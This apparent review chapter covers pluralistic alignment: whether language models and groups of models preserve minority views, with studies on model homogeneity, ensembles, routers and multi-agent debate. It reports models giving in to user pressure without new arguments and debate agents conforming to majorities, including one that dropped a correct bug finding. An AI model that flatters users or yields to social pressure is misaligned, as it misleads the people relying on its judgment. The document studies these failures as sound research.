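Wu and Bodhwani reviewed 70 works available by October 14, 2026, and sorted them by target and by the people whose views counted as the standard. Only 29 papers named both a target and a real human population clearly enough to include. Some belong in more than one cell, which gives 38 entries:

| Target | Whole population | Countries and regions | Subgroups |
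|---|---|---|---|
| Overton | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Steerable | 0 | 7 | 9 |
| Distributional | 3 | 10 | 5 |

The empty cell for steering toward a whole population is unsurprising, since steering usually means choosing some part of it. The two zeros for Overton pluralism are a more serious gap, because the review found no eligible study of whether a model covers the range of views within a particular country or group. A model could include "the Catholic view" in every answer about the family and pass a test on the general population, while leaving out the disagreements among Catholics. People who dissent within a minority are probably the easiest to leave out, and the existing tests for such omissions cover only whole populations.

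The table counts papers regardless of whether their methods succeeded, and a wider search might fill some of the empty cells. Even so, it suggests that there is more reason to trust a claim that a model can imitate a country's survey answers than a claim that it covers the views of that country's citizens. Only the first kind of claim has a body of research supporting it so far.

### The dispute over aggregation

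All three targets describe a model's answers taken together. Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka (2026) argue in *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* that these targets miss what happens to disagreement within a conversation. If 60% of users hold view A, 30% hold B, 8% hold C and 2% hold D, a model that agrees with every user gives answers in exactly those proportions. This is perfect distributional pluralism, yet no user has heard a view other than their own. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* found that coverage falls once users reveal their beliefs, which suggests that real models do shift toward agreeing with each user.

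Vishwarupe and colleagues propose three habits for a model. It should acknowledge that the view it expresses is one of several (scoping), point out when the user's view conflicts with other reasonable ones (signalling), and change its position only for reasons, not because the user insists (repair). Their Pluralistic Repair Score is the average of

S × G × R

over the moments when a user applies pressure. S and G are 1 if scoping and signalling are present and 0 otherwise. R is 1 if the model holds its position with a justification or revises it for good reasons, 0.5 for a mixed case and 0 if it gives in. Because the terms are multiplied, failing at any one of them gives a score of zero.

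In the paper's example, a user plans to put an entire emergency fund into one cryptocurrency. The model warns against it, the user insists without giving any new argument, and the model endorses the plan. Together, the two replies cover both sides, so they would pass a simple coverage test, but their repair score is zero.

The researchers wrote 198 such two-step conversations. Claude Sonnet 4.5 moved toward the user's position in 73% of them, and human coders judged only 18% of its revisions to be principled. It scored 0.21 on average. GPT-4o, tested on 100 of the conversations, moved toward the user in 81% and scored 0.14. These figures are rough. Neither model is recent, the researchers wrote all the prompts, and in a third of them the user's claim was broadly correct, so moving toward it was not necessarily a mistake. Coders also had to count ambiguous revisions as giving in, which would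 lower the score.

The argument is a strong criticism of relying only on aggregate tests, though Vishwarupe and colleagues accept that those tests are still necessary. Their own score would not protect D, because a model talking to a supporter of A could get full marks by mentioning B and keeping its position, without ever mentioning D. How much each approach matters depends on the use. When a model generates a synthetic dataset, there is no user to flatter, so the range of views and their shares across the whole set matter most. In a deliberation loop, a model that changes its position just because an opposing view is repeated will lose minority views, however well it covered them at the start.

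Another objection is that no technical target can settle whose views count. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, argues that alignment is mainly a problem of governance, and that we should ask whether a system is aligned enough, for whom, and what is given up to achieve this. For example, setting the support threshold for a "reasonable" view at 5% removes D, though it looks like a technical detail, and D's supporters usually have no part in the decision. LaCroix wants institutions that let affected communities contest such choices. These institutions would at least make the exclusion visible, although a majority could also use them to keep the threshold where it is.

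## Combining differently trained models

If one model has lost a view, another may still have it. Developers therefore often combine models from several companies, by pooling their answers or by choosing a model for each request. This protects minority views only if the models have lost different ones.

### What a mixture can add

Suppose software picks one of K models at random for each answer, choosing model k with probability π_k. The share of answers that state view y is then

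P_mix(y) = Σ π_k P_k(y),

which is a weighted average of the models' own shares. If no member voices D, the mixture never will, however many models it contains. If one of ten equally weighted models states D 10% of the time and the other nine never do, the mixture states it 1% of the time. A 95% chance of seeing D then takes 299 draws, while the one model that still has the view would need only 29. Mixing therefore mainly helps a developer who doesn't know which model that is.

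A mixture usually makes the answers more varied. Tripto, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *One Model Is Not a Crowd*, prove that it is more diverse than its average member whenever answers from different models are less alike than answers from the same one. With equal weights, the gain is easy to calculate. Let w be the average similarity of two answers from the same model and c the average similarity of two answers from different models. Two random answers come from the same model with probability 1/K, so mixing raises the average difference between answers by

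(1 − 1/K)(w − c).

Using two models gives half of the largest possible gain, and using five gives 80%. If w equals c, adding models gives no gain. The formula also assumes that the models answer separately. Models in a mixed panel can lose their initial differences when they discuss.

### How many independent models there are

Statisticians use a simple formula for sources that tend to make the same mistakes. If n estimates have errors of equal variance, and the errors of any two have a correlation of ρ, averaging them reduces the variance as much as averaging

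n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent estimates would. The table shows how quickly correlation makes extra estimates worthless.

| Correlation | Worth of 5 estimates | Worth of 30 | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 30 | None |
| 0.2 | 2.8 | 4.4 | 5 |
| 0.591 | 1.49 | 1.65 | 1.69 |
| 0.906 | 1.08 | 1.10 | 1.10 |

*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026) is the source of the last two correlations. It analyzes 2.5 million answers from 15 open models to 529 questions about quantities that people can only estimate. Errors had a correlation of 0.591 between draws from different models and 0.906 between draws from the same model. Thirty draws from different models are therefore equivalent to about 1.65 independent ones. Teams of five models with similar accuracy made errors 6.6% smaller than teams that used only one of those models,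 but none of the 4,928 mixtures significantly beat the best single-model team.

A group of models covers a view if at least one member states it, so averaging is the wrong test for coverage. For factual questions, the closest equivalent is how often every model fails on the same question. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, calls this rate β and points out that no vote or choice among the models' answers can be right more than 1 − β of the time. On 330 competition mathematics problems, all 67 models from 21 providers failed on the same 17, so β was 5.2%. The correlations between pairs of models predicted a β of only about 2%.

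Chen also proves that pairwise correlations cannot determine β, and the same is true of lost views. Suppose three models each omit D on half of all questions, and any two of them both omit it on a quarter. These figures are compatible with two very different situations:

- On a quarter of the questions all three models omit D, and on each remaining quarter a different single model does.
- On three quarters of the questions a different pair omits D each time, and on the last quarter nobody does.

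The mixture omits D entirely on a quarter of the questions in the first case and on none in the second. The average similarity between pairs of models can't show this difference, so a developer should count the questions on which every member omits a known view.

*Hidden Clones* (Bugaud, 2026) studied 17 vision-language models, which answer questions about images. Together they were equivalent to between 2.5 and 3.6 independent voters, depending on the test. This estimate uses the eigenvalues of the correlation matrix; the formula above would give fewer than two. Five of the models belonged to one family, and on 1.5% to 6.5% of questions the majority outvoted the best model's correct answer. Voting within each family first, then between families, raised accuracy on those questions from zero to between 18% and 26%. This stops a large family from outvoting everyone else, though a majority vote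 between families would still remove D.

Shared factual errors are only indirect evidence of shared values. Correlated errors suggest similar training, which makes similar opinions more likely. But two models could make the same factual error and still disagree about a tax, and models that never make factual errors could still hold the same political views.

Combining models for accuracy has a different purpose from combining them for diversity. In *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, Douven (2026) had 15 models estimate the probability of events from prediction markets. On 94 questions that were settled after all the models' training data ended, two learned ways of combining the estimates beat each individual model. Douven distinguishes weakly correlated errors, which help a forecast, from spread among the estimates. When the goal is to preserve minority views, the spread itself is valuable, but a combined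 forecast reduces it to one number.

### Agreement on open-ended answers

More direct evidence comes from questions with many acceptable answers. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) built Infinity-Chat, a collection of 26,000 open-ended requests from real users. They collected 50 answers to each of 100 of these requests from each of over 70 models. Among the 25 models they describe in detail, the average embedding similarity between two models' answers ranged from 71% to 82%. Two Qwen models wrote an identical motto for a social media page. Jiang and colleagues warn that a group of models may add little diversity if they were trained similarly.

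This evidence is weaker than it first appears. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) found that answers to the same request can have similar embeddings even when their ideas differ. Between 20% and 32% of pairs with different ideas exceeded a similarity of 0.8, the level the original study treated as convergence. The original study's pairs exceeded it two to three times as often, so some of the effect remains. But neither study measured how similar people's answers are, and people have long used a river as a metaphor for time.

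The metaphors are more informative than the similarity scores. Schaeffer and colleagues labeled 2,150 answers from 43 of the original models and found that 90.2% compared time to a river, as did 80.5% of answers in their own sample of 15 newer models. They emphasize that many rarer metaphors also appeared, so better prompts could bring them out. However, 26 of the 37 metaphors in the newer sample appeared only in answers that listed several metaphors. Pooling ordinary answers with a single metaphor from all 15 models would have missed most of the rare ones.

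In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) avoids embeddings by asking models for one-word answers. He gave 96 requests, such as "Name a tree", to 105 models from more than 20 labs, eight times each. Oak made up 95% of the trees named, and when asked to pick any word, the models chose "serendipity" 46% of the time. Models that avoided the most common answer often agreed on the second most common. For example, mustard made up 91% of the condiments other than ketchup.

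The census also includes a comparison with people, which the other studies lack. Across 20 categories, the most common answer accounted for 69% of model answers and 36% of people's first answers. Parikh gave each model one vote on 14 of these categories. The models' answers were as varied as 2.2 equally common answers, compared with 8.9 for people. When asked for a fruit, about 14% of people said orange, but only three of 828 model answers were orange. An answer more common among people than C is in the running example was therefore almost absent from the whole group of models.

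The people in this comparison were US students from around 2004, and they were naming fruits rather than giving opinions. A broader population would probably have given even more varied answers. On values, the best evidence is the Community Alignment study, in which Zhang and colleagues got better training data from one model writing four answers together than from 21 models answering separately.

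### Comments from 35 models

Tripto and colleagues provide the most thorough test of whether mixing brings models closer to people. They used over two million YouTube comments from 46 news, pop culture and technology channels. The comments date from mid-2018 to mid-2019, early enough to make contamination by AI-written text unlikely. The researchers then had 35 models from nine providers write comments on the same videos in four settings:

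| Setting | Models per video | Prompt |
|---|---|---|
| S | One | Information about the video |
| S_A | One | The same, with each aspect in turn |
| M | Up to about 15 | Information about the video |
| M_A | Up to about 15 | The same, with one aspect for each model |

An aspect is a topic or a way of commenting, such as comparing a phone's technical features. The researchers identified the aspects by grouping the human comments, and found eight or nine per video on average.

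They scored each set of comments on dispersion (how much the comments differ from one another), coverage (the share of human patterns that appear) and alignment (how closely the proportions match the human ones). They measured all three for meaning, language, and social signals such as sentiment, humor and sarcasm.

Human comments had the highest dispersion in meaning, language and social signals. For meaning and language, the two settings with aspects came next and were about equal, followed by several models without aspects and then one model without aspects. For social signals, the order after human comments was several models without aspects, several with aspects, one with aspects, and one without. Aspects also gave the best coverage of meaning, while coverage of language did not differ significantly between settings. Using several models without aspects produced a wide range of social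 signals, but in proportions less like people's. Adding aspects narrowed the range a little and improved the match. Changing one model's sampling settings brought only a marginal gain over the single model without aspects.

Using several models was better than using one, but telling a single model which aspects to write about was even better for variety of meaning. This comparison favors aspects because they came from the human comments, so the models had information about what people had said. In another test on newer videos, a language model worked out the aspects from the video alone, and the gap between human and model comments stayed about the same.

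That gap was smaller in short samples. When people rated sets of ten comments on 30 videos, M_A's comments came close to human ones on diversity but not on naturalness or authenticity. In larger sets, the models' comments lost variety faster than people's. Adding models helped a lot at first and then very little, as the (1 − 1/K) term predicts. The extra variety made little difference in training a program to recognize emotions. The program scored 0.64 with M_A's comments, 0.63 with S's and 0.64 with human comments.

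The study is weaker evidence about minority opinions than its size suggests. For each video, the researchers took at most 400 top-ranked comments and removed toxic ones, so the human sample may have lost unpopular views. An aspect is also broader than a position, so a set of jokes about a politician could fully cover the "humor" aspect without including any from the politician's supporters.

### Choosing a model for each prompt

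A router picks one model for each request instead of pooling answers. Liu and colleagues measured diversity by adding up the quality of all the distinct answers, and found that the best of their 18 models changed from request to request. On real user requests, the best single model scored 23.8%, while choosing the best model for each request would have scored 33.0%.

To approach that limit without running every model, the researchers trained a router on 700 requests for which they already knew the best model. For each of the 18 models, a small neural network estimated from the request alone how likely that model was to give the most diverse set of good answers, and the router picked the model with the highest estimate. On new requests it scored 26.3%, just over a quarter of the possible improvement. When the router chose two models and split the answers between them, the score rose to 26.7%,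 whereas always using the two best models overall scored no higher than using one model. On a separate set of questions, the same router's gain was not statistically significant, but a version that encoded the requests differently scored 40.7%, against 38.6% for the best single model.

Routers designed for accuracy have done worse. The four that Chen tested achieved at most 9% of the possible gain, because it is hard to tell from a question which model will be right when the models disagree.

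A diversity router can also send a request to the wrong model for D, because it favors a model that gives 40 good variations on common positions over one that gives ten answers including D. Training the router on coverage of the views people hold would fix this, but someone would first have to collect those views for the training requests.

### Training models on one another's output

The composition of a group of models matters more when its answers become training data. *Stability and Diversity of Networked Self-Consuming Generative Ecosystems* (2026) represents such a group as a network, in which a weight w_ij determines how much model i learns from model j's output. The possible networks range from one where every w_ii is 1, so each model learns only from its own output, to one where all the models learn from a shared pool.

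Under the theory of Shumailov and colleagues, keeping models completely separate would preserve disagreement across the group even though each model loses it. Each self-training model ends with a single view, which has a 2% chance of being D. With 16 separate models, the chance that at least one ends with D is 1 − 0.98^16, or about 28%, and the chance that all 16 end with A is about one in 3,500. However, anyone who used only one model would never see the other views.

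Hodel and West (2025), in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, tested the shared pool. They divided a fixed amount of Wikipedia text among 1, 2, 4 or 16 copies of a small model, OPT-125m or GPT-2. Each copy trained on its part and generated new text. The researchers then mixed all the new text, divided it equally among the copies, and repeated the process for ten rounds. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts human text better.

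A single model did best at first, since it had all the data, but it deteriorated quickly. Over the full ten rounds, using four models gave the lowest average perplexity. With larger models, of about 350 million parameters, using 16 worked best. Replacing 10% of the generated text with human text in each round hardly changed the best number of models.

Part of this benefit may come from each model training on less bad data, because each of the 16 models gets only a sixteenth of the text. In two further tests that avoid this problem, two models that started with different parts of the text did better than two that started with the same part, and a pair of OPT and GPT-2 did better than two copies of either. Adding similar models did not prevent collapse.

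Separate data therefore slows the decline in quality, but it is less clear whether this preserves minority views. Perplexity is an average over all the text, so losing a view that 2% of people hold would barely affect it. Hodel and West treat a wide spread of perplexity across texts as a sign that a group represents varied information, and this spread narrowed in every group over the ten rounds.

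### Which differences matter

Using models from different vendors helps somewhat. Bugaud found an average correlation of 0.67 within model families and 0.53 between them. Chen found a smaller difference, with 0.53 within and 0.46 between on a mix of subjects, and 0.40 within and 0.38 between on harder questions. Fortuna and Bertalanič could not detect a difference. Models from the same provider also wrote more similar YouTube comments. But models from different vendors often have the same most common answers, as the 95% agreement on oak shows.

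Post-training can change a model's most common answers even when the base model stays the same. Parikh found that two DeepSeek models built from the same base had different most common answers in 40 of 96 categories. The later one, V3.2, was the third most unusual of all 105 models, though much of the difference came from sampling more widely and disappeared at a temperature of 0. Post-training usually makes a model's answers more like those of other models. OLMo 3.1 32B, an open model, gave the group's most common answer 23% of the time before post-training, 54% after fine-tuning on example answers and 57% at the end of post-training.

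Changing the base model alone may achieve less. Part of OLMo's increase came from learning to answer questions at all, and the base models that Parikh examined already ranked the group's favorite first among the leading candidates in 56% to 68% of categories, compared with 17% by chance. Pairing OPT with GPT-2 shows that different base models can slow collapse, but the two differ in both design and training data, and the experiment doesn't show which difference mattered.

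Different training data is the most promising option for minority views, because it can supply arguments the other models lack. No study here compared all four kinds of difference on opinions, but a developer who knows that D is missing would probably gain more from a community model for D, like those Modular Pluralism uses, than from another general-purpose assistant.

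## What happens to disagreement when models discuss

A community model for D can bring that view into a discussion, but the view may be gone by the end. In a typical discussion, several models, or several copies of one model, first answer a question separately. Software then shows each one the others' answers and reasons, along with its own earlier answer, and asks it to answer again. This repeats for a fixed number of rounds or until all the answers match, and the majority answer in the last round usually becomes the group's conclusion. Researchers call the participants agents and the process multi-agent debate. They have mostly used it to improve accuracy on questions with a known answer, where ending the disagreement is part of the aim.

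### Two models of changing opinions

The simplest mathematical account of such a process comes from research on human groups. In the DeGroot model, named after the statistician Morris DeGroot, each opinion is a number, and in every round each participant adopts a weighted average of everyone's opinions:

x_i(k+1) = Σ_j w_ij x_j(k).

Here x_i(k) is participant i's opinion after round k, and w_ij is the weight i gives to participant j. Each participant's weights add up to 1. If three participants start at 0, 0 and 1 and weight everyone equally, all three reach one third after one round and stay there.

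The Friedkin–Johnsen model keeps some weight on each participant's first opinion:

x_i(k+1) = λ Σ_j w_ij x_j(k) + (1 − λ) x_i(0).

If λ is one half, half the weight stays on each participant's first opinion. The two participants who started at 0 move to ½ × ⅓ = 1/6, and the third moves to ½ × ⅓ + ½ = 2/3. The group's average is still one third, so every later round gives the same numbers and the disagreement remains.

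In the running example, suppose each of the 100 participants starts with a level of support for D, which is 1 for its two supporters and 0 for everyone else. With equal DeGroot averaging, all 100 end at 0.02. Average support for D is still 2%, but nobody favors it, so D disappears as soon as each participant has to name one view. If participants instead keep half the weight on their first opinions, D's supporters settle at 0.51 and everyone else at 0.01. D survives narrowly, since its supporters would fall below one half if they kept less than about 49% of the weight on their first opinions.

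### When models leave the starting range

Both rules only average opinions, so nobody can end up above the highest starting opinion or below the lowest. *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation* (Pokharel and Dantu, 2026) tested whether language models stay within this limit. Three copies of a model diagnosed a disease from a list of symptoms and gave a probability for each of their top five candidates. In each of five further rounds, every copy saw its own previous answer and one neighbor's. In one run with Llama 3.1 70B, all three copies started at about 0.60 for the correct disease and the probability later reached 0.93, which neither rule allows.

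To explain this, Pokharel and Dantu add a hidden anchor b_i, an opinion that keeps pulling agent i toward it whatever the others say:

x_i(k+1) = x_i(k) − α Σ_j (x_i(k) − x_j(k)) − β_i (x_i(k) − b_i).

The sum runs over the agent's neighbors, α is the strength of their pull, and β_i is the strength of the anchor's pull. The equation reduces to DeGroot averaging without the last term, and to the Friedkin–Johnsen model when the anchor is the agent's first opinion.

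The researchers ran each of three models 30 times, on ten diseases. They fitted the rules to some runs and used them to predict the changes in others. In the table, a score of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means no better than always predicting the average change.

| Model | Runs that left the starting range by more than 0.10 | Better of the two averaging rules | Hidden anchor |
|---|---|---|---|
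| Llama 3.1 70B | 77% | 0.05 | 0.44 |
| Qwen3 32B | 23% | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 27% | 0.13 | −0.94 |

This is good evidence against simple averaging for Llama, but on average the anchor did not help predict new runs of the other two models. Pokharel and Dantu inferred the anchor from the models' answers, and nobody has found it inside a model. Leaving the range also didn't always lead to the right diagnosis. Llama's groups ended on the right disease 43% of the time, compared with 57% for the other two.

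If anchors exist, assigning D to an agent may not keep D from losing support. The estimated anchor strength was about 0.34 for all three models. Suppose every agent starts with 0.9 support for D but has an anchor at 0.1. The gap between support and anchor shrinks by 34% each round, so after five rounds support falls to about 0.2, even though no agent argued against D.

### How quickly agreement forms

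Shu (2026), in *Unanimity Without Persuasion*, had seven models, each from a different provider, judge whether 600 pieces of computer code were correct. The models first judged alone. In each of three further rounds, every model saw the other six verdicts and up to 400 characters of reasoning for each. On the 291 pieces of code for which every model gave a readable verdict in every round, the share of unanimous verdicts rose from 39.5% before discussion to 95.2% in the first round of discussion, 98.6% in the second and 99.3% in the third.

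The majority's accuracy rose only from 91.8% to 92.4%. At first the majority was wrong about 24 pieces of code, and at least one judge dissented on 16 of them. By the end it was wrong about 22, and no judge dissented on any of them. Most of the lost dissent had been mistaken, since the judges initially disagreed on about 176 pieces and the minority was right on only those 16. But disagreement had occurred on two-thirds of the majority's initial errors, and after the discussion the votes no longer helped identify which verdicts were wrong.

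Shu then repeated the first round of discussion but changed what the judges saw. The table covers 280 pieces of code that were usable in every version.

| What the judges saw before judging again | Unanimous verdicts |
|---|---|
| First verdicts, before any second look | 43.2% |
| Only a request to look again carefully | 83.6% |
| Random verdicts with stock reasons | 78.2% |
| The others' real verdicts, without reasons | 89.6% |
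| The others' real verdicts and reasons | 93.9% |

The other judges' reasons added only 4.3 percentage points to the effect of their verdicts. When the verdicts were random, 89.5% of the judges who changed their minds moved toward the random majority. One judge that had correctly found a bug gave in, citing the majority of reviewers.

The 291 pieces are easier than average because the judges' answers were more often unreadable on disputed code. One judge gave most of the unreadable answers, but with that judge removed, unanimity among the other six still rose from 55.4% to 95.3%.

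*Who Convinced Whom?* (Batra, Thukral and colleagues, 2026) found that divided agents are much more likely to reach agreement when they see one another's responses. The researchers had groups of three copies of a small open model debate 2,400 questions, a third of which were about values and moral judgment. In a comparison they call reflection, the agents answered the same questions for the same number of rounds without seeing one another's responses. On 600 of the questions, the researchers continued for twelve rounds. Among groups that started out divided, 94% to 99% were unanimous after debate, compared with about 36% after reflection.

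In Shu's test, by contrast, about 71% of the initially divided panels became unanimous just from taking a second look. One possible reason is that Shu's judges had only two verdicts to choose from, on code that was definitely right or wrong. A developer therefore can't assume that private revision will preserve disagreement, but on some questions it probably preserves much more than debate does.

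Debate also produced unanimous wrong answers 3.1 to 7.4 percentage points more often than reflection did. After twelve rounds of debate, the agents' errors were so correlated that three agents were equivalent to only 1.02 to 1.07 independent voters, compared with 1.70 to 2.10 after reflection.

Batra and colleagues also interrupted agents that were about to change their answer. During debate, the new answer was fixed before the agent wrote any reasoning, once it had read the others' messages, in 49% to 65% of cases. With reflection, the figure was 13% to 35%. An agent's written explanation for moving from D to A is therefore weak evidence that those reasons caused the switch.

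Batra and colleagues found that, on values questions, the reasons in another agent's message accounted for 66% to 70% of how far it shifted an agent's preference, and the bare answer accounted for the rest. This seems to conflict with Shu's finding that verdicts alone produce most of the agreement, but even a small shift in preference may be enough to change the verdict of a judge that was already unsure.

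### Facts that disappear along with the disagreement

An agent can keep its position and still drop the facts that explain it. *The Deliberative Illusion* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) introduces DelibTrace, a test that tracks facts and stances separately. It has 710 ethical cases on which human judges had disagreed and 1,044 news stories about disputed public issues, each with a yes-or-no question. GPT-5 split the background of each case into single facts and marked those whose omission could change how someone understood the issue. Each agent received some of the facts and a starting stance. Almost all the facts appeared in the agents' opening statements.

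After three rounds, 22% to 72% of the critical facts appeared in no agent's answer, depending on the model, the type of case and the communication network. Discussion caused most of the loss. With GPT-4.1 on the news stories, the agents lost 67.8% of the critical facts when they talked but only 19.2% when they revised their answers alone. The surviving facts tended to be more abstract than the lost ones. GPT-5 rated the remaining facts as misleading about the issue in 64.5% of the ethical cases and 58.4% of the news stories.

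Some of this loss is ordinary summarizing, since a fact counts as lost if the latest answers omit it, even though it is still in the transcript. Which facts are critical is also partly subjective, and human reviewers agreed with GPT-5's labels only 77% of the time. But the loss also affected judgments. In a separate set of less controversial cases that a single model had judged correctly with all the facts, the group judged 19.2% wrongly.

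The agents' stances also converged. In 59% to 76% of cases, the final majority matched the answer the model would have given without any discussion. This is consistent with that answer acting as an anchor, though two yes-or-no answers will often match by chance.

Mixing models from different companies may not in itself help a group keep more facts. A group of GPT-4.1, Gemini 3 and Qwen 3.5 kept 59.8% of the critical facts in the news stories, while a group of three GPT models kept 35.7%. But groups of only Gemini kept 62% to 65%, and groups of only Qwen kept 70% to 72%, so the mixed group may have done better than the GPT group simply because it included two models that lose fewer facts.

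### When discussion corrects the majority

Discussion can also lead a group to adopt a minority's correct answer. In Batra and colleagues' study, groups that started with a 2–1 split and became unanimous settled on the initial majority's answer 73% to 83% of the time. The rest settled on the lone agent's answer or a new one.

*Measuring Collapse and Correction in Homogeneous-Panel LLM Debate* (Li, Liu and Yuen, 2026) counts how often debate turns a correct majority into a wrong one (a collapse) and how often it does the reverse (a correction). Looking only at final accuracy can hide both. In one set of 200 questions, debate lowered the number of correct majorities from 152 to 151, the net result of six collapses and five corrections.

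The main data are 6,925 debates on multiple-choice exam questions, each among three copies of one model, including 253 collapses. In the 6,525 debates by models run on local computers, keeping each group's initial majority answer would have prevented 251 collapses but also 804 corrections, reducing accuracy by 8.5 percentage points. This is a strong argument against banning discussion altogether for questions with a right answer.

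The benefit varies between models and may not require an exchange of arguments. In later experiments, agents that revised privately were 1.4 to 4.8 percentage points less accurate than agents that debated when ties counted as wrong answers. When ties received partial credit, private revision ranged from 1.6 points less accurate than debate to 0.4 points more accurate. So part of debate's advantage came from settling ties, which any voting rule with a tiebreak could do. Models trained to reason at length before answering also had collapses and corrections.

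On a factual question, D could be right, and discussion gives the models some chance of settling on it. A question about values has no answer key, so a move from D to A can't be counted as a correction. Convergence that improves scores on an exam may just remove a position when the question is about values.

### Questions without a right answer

In *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025) used 1,000 everyday moral dilemmas from Reddit, choosing those that had most divided commenters. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash debated in pairs, for up to four rounds, who was at fault. Their instructions were to change their verdict if necessary, but not just to reach agreement.

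When two models answered at the same time, they disagreed at first on 34% to 47% of the dilemmas, and 62% to 82% of those disagreements ended in agreement. Which view survived depended heavily on which model held it. GPT-4.1 changed its first verdict in at most 3.1% of dilemmas, while the other two models changed theirs in 28% to 41%. GPT-4.1 also cleared the person telling the story far more often than the others did, so the others moved toward its more lenient verdicts. If a view's only advocate is a model that yields easily, that view will probably lose for reasons unrelated to its merits.

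Other work suggests that groups can shift in a particular moral direction. *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (2025) reports that when copies of one model discuss moral dilemmas, they shift toward judging actions by their total benefit, which it calls a "utilitarian boost". *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (2026) attributes such shifts to individual bias combined with conformity, and finds that mixing different agents makes a group less likely to settle on a biased answer.

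### Changing how models exchange answers

Researchers have tried several changes to the discussion loop. Few tests measured both stances and facts, and some changes helped only one of them.

| Change | Stances | Facts and reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer rounds | Little help | Fewer facts lost |
| Answering at the same time instead of in turn | More disagreement remains | Not tested |
| Writing alone before discussing | Not tested | More varied ideas at first |
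| Chain or tree networks | Still converge | No consistent help, and sometimes more loss |
| Small subgroups | Not tested | Criticism lasts longer |
| Required grounds for claims | Not tested | Less empty agreement, more uniform reasoning |
| Instructions to resist or persuade | More disagreement remains | Little change in facts |

In Shu's experiment, **stopping after one round** would have preserved very little dissent, because 93% of the increase in unanimity came in that round. Li and colleagues similarly found that 59% of collapses began in the first round. Facts disappear more gradually. GPT-4.1's groups retained 66% of the critical facts in the news stories after one round, 44% after two and 32% after three. *Minority Sentinel* (2026), a system for deciding when to overturn a majority, uses only two rounds to limit convergence and requires agents to say whether they changed position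 and why. Saving the agents' answers from before the discussion is easier than imposing any of these limits and keeps every view they started with.

**Restricted visibility.** Taking turns gives the first speaker a large advantage. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered first and GPT-4.1 could read its verdict before replying, the two agreed in the first round on nearly 90% of the Reddit dilemmas. When GPT-4.1 went first, they agreed on about 40%. When they answered simultaneously, they agreed on 66%. When all three models took turns, they reached consensus on nearly every dilemma. Having agents answer simultaneously is therefore an easy way to preserve some disagreement, although much of it still disappears in later rounds.

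Agents also produce more varied ideas when they write alone first. In *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Chen, Tong and colleagues (2026) had groups of agents write research proposals. Some groups used the nominal group technique, a method from human meetings in which everyone writes down ideas before discussion. These groups started with more varied ideas than groups that talked from the beginning. The researchers measured diversity with embeddings of the proposals, so the result doesn't show that opposing positions would survive discussion.

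**Communication networks.** If each agent hears from only a few others, a view might last longer in one part of the network. DelibTrace compared groups where all agents could read each other with groups linked in a chain or a branching tree. Stances converged in all three networks. On the ethical cases, groups of GPT-4.1 agents lost 54% of the critical facts when everyone was connected and about 64% in a chain or tree. For the other two models, the loss differed by three percentage points or less between networks.

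Dividing agents into subgroups gave better results in the proposal experiment, where criticism stayed strongest in the second half of the discussion. The benefit may depend on the model, since subgroups reduced diversity with o1-mini, an early reasoning model. Going from three to seven agents raised the Vendi score, the effective number of different proposals, only from about 3.1 to 3.3. *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus* (2026) describes a trade-off between agreeing quickly and settling on a single shared agreement in networks of 16 agents that were forming conventions. It leaves open whether the trade-off also applies to questions of truth.

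In *The Consistency Illusion*, Wang and Yang (2026) required agents to support each medical claim with a named fact, mechanism or guideline. During discussion, each agent also had to agree with, disagree with or extend a specific claim by another agent, and could switch answers only after seeing better grounds or finding its own mistake. Wang and Yang tested this on about 1,000 exam questions. For each of two exams, they examined the 50 correct answers on which the agents' reasoning differed most.

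In ordinary debate, an agent adopted the majority answer without any reasoning in 11 and 15 of those 50 cases. When agents had to give grounds, none did. Cases in which agents cited conflicting facts rose from 2 and 1 to 12 and 15, so the format also exposed disagreements that vague wording had hidden. But cases in which they reached the same answer by different, compatible routes fell from 23 and 18 to zero. That may be desirable in medicine, but if supporters of D had both a religious and an economic argument for it, a similar rule might leave only one. Accuracy did not change significantly, and the study did not test whether minority answers survived.

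**Instructions to disagree.** Telling agents to be stubborn kept stances much more diverse in DelibTrace, but it hardly changed how many facts survived. On the Reddit dilemmas, models told to focus on convincing their opponent changed their verdicts less often and reached consensus less often. Models told to give consensus the same priority as correctness changed their verdicts more often but did not agree more. These results fit Jang and colleagues' finding that restating a persona's position greatly reduces switching. They also help explain why personas produced fewer new kinds of opinion in Yao's group discussions than in single calls, since the personas were not told to maintain their positions in those discussions.

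An agent that never changes its position can preserve a false claim, just as it can preserve a neglected view. Wan and colleagues gave one agent in each news discussion false information and an opposing stance, while the others had true but partial evidence. When all the agents were connected, the false information appeared in 58.9% of the final outputs. GPT-4.1 had identified all of these falsehoods when it could read the full story, so the other agents probably failed to reject them because no agent had all the facts.

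## Turning a discussion into an output without dropping dissent

A view can last through a whole discussion and still be left out of the summary. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested how well 18 language models summarize opinions. The researchers asked 300 people in the United States for their opinions on each of ten questions about technology, social media and public policy, and the models summarized the 3,000 answers. The summaries tended to underrepresent minority stances, even though the participants had not discussed anything and the models were given all the opinions. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) cites evidence that the order in which a model receives the comments also affects its summary.

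The form of the output matters too. Suppose that after 100 people discuss a tax, 60 want to raise it (A), 30 want to keep it as it is (B), 8 want to lower it (C) and 2 want to abolish it (D).

| Output | What it contains | What happens to D | Is there a decision? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority answer | "Raise the tax" | Omitted | Yes |
| One consensus statement | Wording that most people accept, such as "Any change should be fair and gradual" | May get a phrase or nothing | Sometimes |
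| Proportional set of ten statements | Six for A, three for B, and one for C and D together | Shares a statement with C | No |
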